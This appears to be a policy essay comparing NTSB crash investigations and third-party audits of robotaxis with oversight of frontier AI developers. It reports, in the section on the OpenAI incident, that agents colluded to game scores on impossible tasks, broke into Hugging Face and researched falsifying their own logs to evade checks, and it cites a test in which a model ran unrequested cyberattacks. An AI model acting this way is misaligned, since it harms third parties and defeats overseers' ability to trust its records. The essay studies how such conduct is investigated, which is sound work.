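| 2020, to NHTSA: assess whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse make it unreasonably dangerous | NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 |

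NHTSA did roughly what the NTSB wanted only in the last case, and a series of Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles may have influenced it more than the NTSB did. The recall added stronger checks on drivers' attention, six years after the NTSB asked Tesla for them. If NHTSA had fully adopted the 2017 recommendation on reporting, outsiders would not have to estimate how far Tesla's robotaxis drive.

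Responses can be slow for established technologies too. In January 2025, a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Eighteen months later, the NTSB's chair was still asking Congress to agree on a bill addressing the board's recommendations (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

### The Waymo inquiries

In January 2026 the NTSB began investigating Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The cars had not hit anything, so Waymo did not have to report these events under the Standing General Order. The school district had documented them, and its buses carry cameras that film passing traffic.

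NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a January 12 incident that crash statistics could not have explained. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

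Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. The January incident suggests that better software may not be enough if the person helping the car gives it the wrong answer, though the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The investigators later added an incident from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

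In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23. She had run into the road from between stopped vehicles. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone before it braked, and that her injuries were minor. Waymo has said that its car slowed to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have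 hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB can examine that comparison using evidence an outside critic could not get.

Waymo is a party to both investigations, but it is not the only organisation helping investigators establish the facts. The Austin school district is also a party to the first, and the Santa Monica police to the second. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief welcomed the Austin inquiry as a chance to give the NTSB "transparent insights" into the company's approach.

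Neither investigation had produced a final report by early December, which is normal. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the Austin report to take 12 to 24 months. It may therefore not arrive until early 2028, by which time Waymo will have changed its software many times.

### Six days at OpenAI

No law gave anyone powers like the NTSB's to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI investigated its own failure and engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine how the agents had behaved.

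On July 28, METR set out what an independent investigation should involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR wanted, including the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR reached a narrower agreement with OpenAI the next day.

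Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. On August 26 they published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, which they used to analyse the records.

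The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It provided the larger set on their third visit, so a two-day inquiry would have missed most of the transcripts.

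OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have grown out of an effort to learn how the scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in. Some also researched how to falsify the records of their actions to get past a check that OpenAI had never set up.

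This explanation is more useful than "the model escaped" because it identifies faulty tasks and shared infrastructure as contributing conditions, which other developers could look for in their own tests.

The investigators could not answer all their questions. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the model responsible for most of the activity, so they could not run it. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries they found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

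Three people could not read so much material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR reported that its analysis agents made errors and sometimes judged the agents they were studying too charitably. It found no case of its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

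OpenAI also agreed to only seven questions and chose the dates the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned fixes would work. They also left out the agents' later intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems. An inquiry into the Tempe crash with similar limits could have described what the car did in the 5.6 seconds before impact, but not Uber's safety culture.

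OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, and its feedback led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the removals noted in the text. METR also admitted that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, though it stood by its findings.

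Even so, the public learned more than it would have from OpenAI alone. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticized the company's own report, published the same day, for containing almost none of the models' actual words.

### The two kinds of inquiry compared

| Power or condition | NTSB | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an inquiry | The NTSB decides | OpenAI had to agree |
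| Scope | The NTSB decides, and can examine regulators too | Seven agreed questions and dates set by OpenAI |
| Getting evidence | Subpoenas, inspections and interviews | Whatever OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Time | Often 12 to 24 months, with early facts in about 30 days | Six days on site; report four weeks after the agreement |
| The company's role | Helps with facts but is excluded from the analysis | Supplied data, answered questions and commented on the draft |
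| Control of the text | The board, subject to laws protecting some information | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Published evidence | A public docket | Selected extracts in the report |
| Recommendations | Addressed to named organisations, which need not follow them | Remedies were outside the agreed scope |

METR's advantage was speed, which gave the public a detailed account less than seven weeks after the attack, while other developers were still running similar tests. OpenAI also deserves credit for opening a live investigation to outsiders and then providing more data than it had first offered. But a company with more to hide could have refused access. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted a law requiring NTSB-style access once an incident passes a set severity.

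### Proposals for an AI incident board

Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the five-member board would have subpoena power but no regulatory role, and it would have to publish its findings and recommendations. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. It also reports critics' argument that companies have a conflict of interest when they investigate their own breaches.

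The bill's board is closely modeled on the NTSB, but it would investigate cybersecurity incidents that affect federal civilian systems or other systems, especially those that support critical infrastructure. An incident affecting Hugging Face might qualify, since many companies depend on it. The board might not be able to investigate a case where a model helped someone make a biological weapon, or disabled its developer's monitoring without affecting anyone outside. The bill would be more useful if it covered serious AI incidents of any kind.

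The idea has support from both parties. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on one such proposal in November, after a series of technology outages. Two other bills address parts of the problem. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). A House bill backed by Representative Ted Lieu would require incident reports, the preservation of forensic records and a way to shut models down (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

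In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a weaker board for cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which combined officials with security executives from private companies and had no subpoena power. Microsoft still cooperated with its investigation of how hackers had got into officials' email, and the board's severe 2024 report blamed the company's avoidable errors and inadequate security culture. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish, though Brown's removal from the NTSB shows that its members could still be dismissed.

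A new AI board would also lack a partner like NHTSA, which can act when the NTSB finds a dangerous defect, so it would have to address its advice to developers, states and Congress. Lawmakers could require developers to answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days, as the Secretary of Transportation must do for NTSB recommendations. A developer could still refuse to follow a recommendation, but it would have to explain why.

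### Expertise, secrecy and dependence on the developer

Few people understand frontier models well enough to investigate them, and developers can pay them far more than a government agency can. METR itself depends on good working relationships with the companies it studies. A small permanent staff could bring in specialists for each case, as long as they had no recent financial ties to the developer. That rule would exclude some of the best candidates, but an AI board could be selective about its cases, as the NTSB is about crashes. If it took on three or four serious incidents a year, it would need only dozens of experts.

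National security is a stronger objection, because an NTSB-style docket could expose security details that developers have good reason to withhold. Federal law already bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, although the agency can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise keep dangerous technical details in a restricted annex, as long as the board itself decided what went there after hearing from the developer and security agencies.

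An intrusion by an AI agent may be a crime as well as a safety incident. When the Attorney General concludes that a transport accident was probably a deliberate criminal act, the NTSB hands the lead role to the FBI. That rule is hard to apply to an agent that broke into a computer without anyone telling it to. Congress would have to decide who leads the investigation, or safety investigators could lose access to the evidence in the most serious cases.

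Some evidence may make sense only to the company that produced it. METR at first thought a label in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, and learned on its third visit that it was an agent's name. The NTSB had similar difficulties with Uber's software and dealt with them by admitting Uber's engineers as a party to the investigation. An AI board could do the same, but it should also admit the victim. Hugging Face, the victim in METR's case, published its own timeline of the attack, so METR could check the date it cut the agents off against the transcripts.

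### Replaying an incident

Investigators of AI incidents have some advantages over crash investigators. METR could read what hundreds of agents had written as they decided what to do. This written reasoning may not fully reflect what caused the agents' behaviour, but crash investigators rarely get anything comparable. The driver may have died, and the impact may have destroyed the recorder.

Investigators can also run a model again, whereas they can only simulate a fatal crash with a more attentive driver. They could give the model the same kind of task a thousand times, changing one condition at a time, to see what makes it misbehave. If impossible tasks helped to cause the Hugging Face attack, for example, agents with achievable tasks should cheat less often.

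These advantages depend on what the developer has kept and will share. METR's transcripts contained gaps and falsified entries, and crash investigators do not have to deal with agents that can alter their records. Recreating the interactions of 1,200 agents exactly would also be difficult. OpenAI locked away the main model, which was a sensible safety measure but meant that METR could not run it at all.

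A law should require developers to preserve the model, the test environment and the original logs after a serious incident, with copies of the logs stored where the agents cannot reach them. The developer could keep the model locked, as long as investigators could run it in a secure, isolated facility. Airlines must similarly preserve the wreckage and recorders after a crash until the NTSB takes custody of them.

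## Third-party verification of safety claims

Outsiders can also check a company's safety claims before anything goes wrong. In the US, automated vehicle companies have mostly arranged these checks themselves, and NHTSA gave up its one attempt at a national programme in June 2026. Frontier AI developers face firmer requirements. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and the EU's Code of Practice already calls for outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk.

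### Reviews that driving companies buy

An outside reviewer usually examines a company's safety case, its argument that its vehicles are safe enough. Before running trucks at scale with nobody on board, Gatik, which moves freight between warehouses, hired TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, and Edge Case Research, which specialises in the risks of autonomous vehicles (Tech Brew, 2024). Edge Case also spent three months reviewing the safety case of Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. According to the trade site EVMagz, the auditors used an industry guide to assessing safety cases and an international standard for assuring systems and software.

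These reviews improve on the safety self-assessments that companies send to NHTSA, some of which read like marketing brochures, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025). A reviewer with access to internal evidence can find gaps that readers of a self-assessment can't. But the company picks the reviewer, sets the scope and can publish only the verdict, or nothing if the review goes badly. Edge Case found Aurora's safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". The public can't tell from that verdict which of Aurora's claims had the weakest evidence.

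A favorable audit of a company's procedures also provides little evidence of how well they work on a given day. Two months after Waymo announced the audit of its remote assistance, a remote assistant gave one of its cars the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. This doesn't show that TÜV SÜD did poor work. An auditor can confirm that a company trains and supervises its remote staff, but someone has to test the staff's answers to find out how often they are wrong.

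### AV STEP

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a public version of these reviews in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (AV STEP). Companies that volunteered would submit an independent assessment and regular data. In return, they could get a route to exemptions designed for automated vehicles, and taking part might earn them public trust.

The assessor would judge whether the company followed relevant industry standards, whether evidence supported the claims in its safety case, and whether it trained its staff properly. The assessor would even consider whether managers discouraged people from raising safety concerns. NHTSA's draft rules dealt with several weaknesses of privately bought reviews:

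- The assessor could not have a financial stake in the company, belong to it or charge a fee that depended on the result.
- The company had to disclose any other assessments it had started, including those it had ended early, so NHTSA could see whether it had shopped around for a favourable one.
- The assessor had to report any limits on its access and explain which later changes to the vehicles its findings would still cover.
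- The company had to explain what it had done about each recommendation.
- NHTSA could speak to the assessor without restriction.

Companies in AV STEP would also have reported their mileage every quarter, by zip code and hour of the day. NHTSA planned to publish much of what it received, so the program could have supplied the exposure data that the Standing General Order does not collect.

NHTSA said that no existing test could conclusively determine whether an automated driving system was safe, and that admission to the programme would not be an assurance of safety.

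NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. The agency had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving but concluded that few companies would join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessors and disagreed over how much to leave to the states.

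The industry's forecast was believable. A company whose vehicles met the existing standards could already put them on the road without a review, so joining AV STEP would have meant more paperwork and public scrutiny. Companies that needed exemptions had a better reason to join, but NHTSA had streamlined its ordinary exemption process. A voluntary scheme has to offer companies something they want and can't easily get elsewhere.

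### Illinois makes audits compulsory

The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire third-party auditors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as a move beyond relying on documents that developers write about themselves. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the requirement takes effect has 90 days to hire its first auditor.

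The auditor must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest, according to the National Law Review. It must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assess the developer's internal controls, the procedures for making sure staff follow its policies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report. It must send both documents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The law also covers the auditor's access and how long the results must be kept (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

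Readers should therefore learn more than they did from Edge Case's verdict on Aurora, though how much more depends on the redactions. The Attorney General can seek a fine if a developer fails to get an audit. The National Law Review lists failing to follow one's own safety framework as a violation, but does not list receiving a critical audit report. A critical report could therefore provide much of the Attorney General's case against the developer, and could also give the developer a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

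### How an unsafe model can pass

An audit under the Illinois law checks whether the developer complied with the Act, including whether it followed its own framework. An evaluation tests the model, so a company can do well in one and badly in the other.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack when asked, and to adding filters if the model can. The developer runs the tests, finds that the model can, and adds the filters. An auditor correctly reports that the developer complied. An outside evaluator then gives the same model an ordinary programming job, and in three runs out of ten the model breaks into another company's systems because that is the quickest way to finish. The developer has still complied with its framework, because the framework did not cover attacks that nobody requested.

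The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found behaviour of this kind in simulated tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the filters were off, the results do not describe the product that most customers use. But they concern a risk that an auditor would have no reason to examine unless the framework or the law mentioned it.

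Conversely, a developer might fail the audit without endangering anyone, for example by forgetting to run a test it had promised on a harmless model.

Auditors can discover things that evaluators can't learn by testing a finished model, such as whether managers overruled the safety team or the company skipped its own review when a rival released a product. Illinois requires large developers to be audited every year, but for outside evaluations it only requires them to disclose how the evaluators were involved. Lawmakers could ask auditors to judge whether a developer's safety framework omits any serious known risk, as well as whether the developer followed it. That would make audits harder and their findings more open to dispute, but it would catch a developer that follows a framework with such an omission.

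### California regulates auditors that nobody must hire

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who might do such audits.

Under the first, SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and selection criteria, so there may be no designated organizations by then. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

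A verification organisation must stay free of the control of the company it assesses, but may charge that company a reasonable market rate as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end a designation over a conflict of interest, a material misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity, among other failings. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its funding or governance. The law does not require organisations to report what they found at any developer and, unlike AV STEP, it has no rule on disclosing abandoned assessments.

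Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the framework as voluntary when it announced the signing. No developer has to hire a verification organisation before releasing a model. An early draft gave developers a strong incentive to hire one: if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In the final law, an audit done to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

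Dropping the presumption was sensible, because a developer with a lenient certifier could have used the certificate against the people its model had harmed. But dropping it leaves California with the problem that caused AV STEP to fail, which is that developers with something to hide can stay out. Developers confident in their models may still want the state-approved label to reassure customers or insurers.

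The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits covered by the law. Under the rules, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must not have a financial or employment relationship with a company it audits that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It must give the company a signed report and may not punish its own employees for whistleblowing. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

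An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a well-paying developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The 12-month ban would have made it harder to recruit auditors from a small pool of experts, but even a six-month ban would have removed much of the temptation to be lenient.

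California's two laws will take years to produce anything Illinois can use. Illinois audits begin a year before the California register has to open. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published on October 28 by the Transparency Coalition, which had supported the California laws, also points to Virginia. Legislators there have told a joint commission to study licensing AI auditors, and could consider a bill in early 2027.

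### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

A developer that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators and must give them enough time, information and access, which can include a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. Access to that version matters because an evaluator who sees only the model with its safeguards in place may measure the safeguards instead of the model.

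The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer in a hurry could write the call so narrowly that no applicant qualifies, then go ahead after four weeks.

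The developer sends its results to the European Commission's AI Office, with the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows, but publishes a summary only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. If the tests go badly, the developer decides under the Code whether the risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can demand corrective steps or impose fines under the AI Act. Developers that refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, must show another way that they comply with the Act.

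### Evaluators inside the company, and the accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers let third-party evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic unilaterally committed to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

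A developer may release several models between yearly audits. An evaluator embedded at the company could examine those models and see a worrying result before the company had decided how to describe it. METR's investigators, by comparison, had six days at OpenAI and received most of the transcripts only on their third visit.

But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to share its views. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. A 2009 review led by David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Those examiners were public employees with legal powers, whereas embedded AI evaluators work under whatever terms the company agrees to, and no law stops the company from ending the arrangement. The pledges would be worth much more if the evaluators could publish without the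 company's approval, warn a government directly, and serve a fixed term that the company could not cut short.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on promises. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and Gizmodo reported that on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". That role may include overseeing the accord.

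An auditor hired by a board committee could be more independent of the managers whose work it checks. Listed American companies already have an audit committee of independent directors hire the accountants who audit their books. But the directors still represent shareholders, who may prefer an early release to a cautious one. The auditor would protect the public better if it also reported to an official who could act on the findings.

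### Government evaluators

Governments can test models themselves. The UK's AISI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has tested leading models before release. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. Its predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

A government evaluator doesn't need the developer to hire it again next year. It can also use classified information about weapons or foreign hackers that a private firm may never see. But AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, and it can't block a release. If it published results that a developer considered unfair, the developer could refuse to provide its next model. A minister trying to attract AI investment also may not welcome an alarming report about the investor. The AI Office is in a stronger position than AISI because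 it can require access under the AI Act.

| Check | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who sees the result | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | Set by the Act | The public and the state see a summary and a redacted report | Fines if the developer broke the Act or its own framework |
| California's verification organisations | Any developer that wants one | Agreed by contract | SB 813 does not require publication | No penalty under SB 813 |
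| EU Code evaluators | The developer chooses; the Code does not ban payment | Can include a version with few safeguards | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The AI Office can demand changes or impose fines |
| Embedded evaluators | No law decides | Whatever the company grants | Depends on the agreement | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord's auditor | No law decides | No law decides | No law decides | No legal penalty |
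| UK AISI | The government | Whatever the developer grants | The developer, and the public when AISI publishes | AISI cannot block a release |

### Levels of assurance

The word "audited" can describe a few days of reading documents or a year of unrestricted access. Accountants use separate terms for lighter and more thorough checks. In a "limited assurance" engagement, they say only that they noticed nothing wrong. "Reasonable assurance" requires much more testing and lets them state that the accounts are right in all important respects.

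In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a similar scale for AI, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. They propose the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

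A published level would help readers compare reports. If two developers both passed their Illinois audits, an investor or a legislator could see that one auditor had read policies and interviewed managers while the other had searched the company's logs. SB 813 makes a published level easier to adopt because it requires California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable. The public might mistake a high level for a high safety score, even though an auditor could also reach a thoroughly supported conclusion that a model is dangerous.

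### Protecting researchers whom nobody hired

Some of the most useful tests may come from researchers working without a contract from the developer. But trying to make a model misbehave may break the developer's terms of service, and the developer could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to promise not to do either to people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. In their report to California, Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators.

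SB 53 protects employees who report risks, but neither it nor SB 813 protects outside researchers. Signatories to the EU Code agree not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they admit after a model's release, as long as the evaluators avoid harming users or public safety and follow a disclosure procedure. Developers can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, which gives them time to fix a flaw without letting them suppress the findings.

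The best objection to protecting researchers is that a criminal caught probing a model could claim to be one, and developers can't easily tell the two apart from a list of prompts. A legislature could protect researchers who register in advance, tell the developer promptly what they found, and don't use a flaw against anyone else's systems. It could still let developers block suspicious accounts at once, provided that registered researchers could appeal to someone outside the company.

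### Capture, cost and a shortage of auditors

Fear of losing its reputation does not always keep an auditor honest. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company finances, and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The group sees this as a reason to trust auditors, since a single fraud can destroy one. But Andersen had just as much to lose when it approved Enron's accounts. Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so an honest report would have put those fees at risk.

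Banning fees that depend on the result, as SB 813 does, does not solve this problem because the auditor still wants next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a stronger remedy. Factories had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

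Checking an AI model is much harder than repeating a smokestack reading, so the same reform might achieve less. Still, Illinois, which already charges large developers fees, could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund. California could do the same with its verification organisations if it ever makes audits compulsory.

Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share from the largest developers. The cost to auditors may matter more. METR used about $400,000 of free model access from OpenAI for its inquiry, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A small non-profit could rarely pay that itself, but an auditor that accepts free access depends on the developer's goodwill. The law could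 require developers to provide free access for every audit, so that auditors don't have to ask for it.

It may be harder to find enough competent auditors. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Without them, the Chamber argued, a register would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The final laws partly address this by having the state publish criteria for verification organisations a year before the ban on unregistered auditors begins. But publishing criteria doesn't train auditors, and in November Ziosi et al. concluded that California still needed to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

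Accounting firms could fill part of the gap. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements because they already answer to the California Board of Accountancy. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, but most have little experience testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Illinois could let an accounting firm lead the audit if a specialist evaluator examined the technical claims and signed that part of the report. Only a handful of developers are likely to need audits in 2028, so a few such teams would be enough at first.

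## Where the comparison with driving fails

Even a competent, independent auditor of a frontier developer would face problems that a robotaxi auditor rarely has. The worst AI harms are too rare to measure by counting incidents, many incidents leave no trace outside the developer, and some models can detect when they are being tested. These differences weaken some disclosure tools much more than others. However, a few features of AI make it easier to oversee than driving.

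### Too few disasters to count

Suppose a harmful event has probability r in each unit of exposure, such as a mile. If the units are independent, the chance of completing n of them without an event is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below r, a company needs a record without events long enough that a product with rate r would have only a 5% chance of achieving it. Because e^(−3) is roughly 0.05, rn must be about 3, so the company needs about 3/r units without an event.

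| Claim, with 95% confidence | Exposure needed without an event |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | About 3.9 million miles |
| Fewer than 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles | About 270 million miles |
| A harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 100 test prompts | About 300 prompts |
| Less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per system-year | 30,000 system-years |

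The second row uses the American death rate for 2025. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes no fatal crashes, but real fleets have them, and estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

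Waymo had driven 200 million miles by February 2026 with two fatalities, according to Issues in Science and Technology. That is one death per 100 million miles, slightly below the human rate. But with only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three per 100 million. Waymo's safety case is much stronger on injuries and airbag deployments, which happen often enough to compare with human rates.

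For AI catastrophes, the wait would be far too long. Suppose a government wanted the chance of catastrophe to be below 1 in 10,000 per system-year (one frontier model in service for one year). With 30 models in service, it would take 1,000 years to collect the 30,000 event-free system-years in the table, and developers replace their models within months. The government's target isn't especially strict, since 100 models that just met it would cause a catastrophe about once a century.

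Incident reports can therefore reveal a danger, but even when developers file them honestly, they can't establish that a model won't cause a rare disaster. A record without catastrophes provides almost no evidence about the risk of one.

In driving, injury counts partly make up for having too few deaths to measure safety. Minor AI incidents might serve the same purpose. But Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites a principle from medical research that a substitute measure is useful only if it predicts the outcome that matters. Without a record of AI catastrophes, nobody can check which minor incidents predict them.

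The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to rule out a harm that occurs in 1% of answers. But a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass the test 59% of the time, and one that does so half as often would pass 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart.

A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Kaur considers a hypothetical campaign by human testers that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it failed to break a model, that result would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts testing for a 1-in-1,000 harm. A campaign that broke safe and unsafe models equally often would provide no evidence, so readers of a system card can't interpret the number of successful attacks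 unless they also know how often the campaign would break each kind of model.

Some safety engineers object that RAND's calculation leaves out everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list, proposes asking instead how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence developers already had from their precautions. This approach is more realistic, and AI developers can also combine several kinds of evidence. But nobody can yet explain a large language model in as much detail as engineers can explain why a brake should work, so there is less prior confidence for a clean record to strengthen.

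### Harm without outside witnesses

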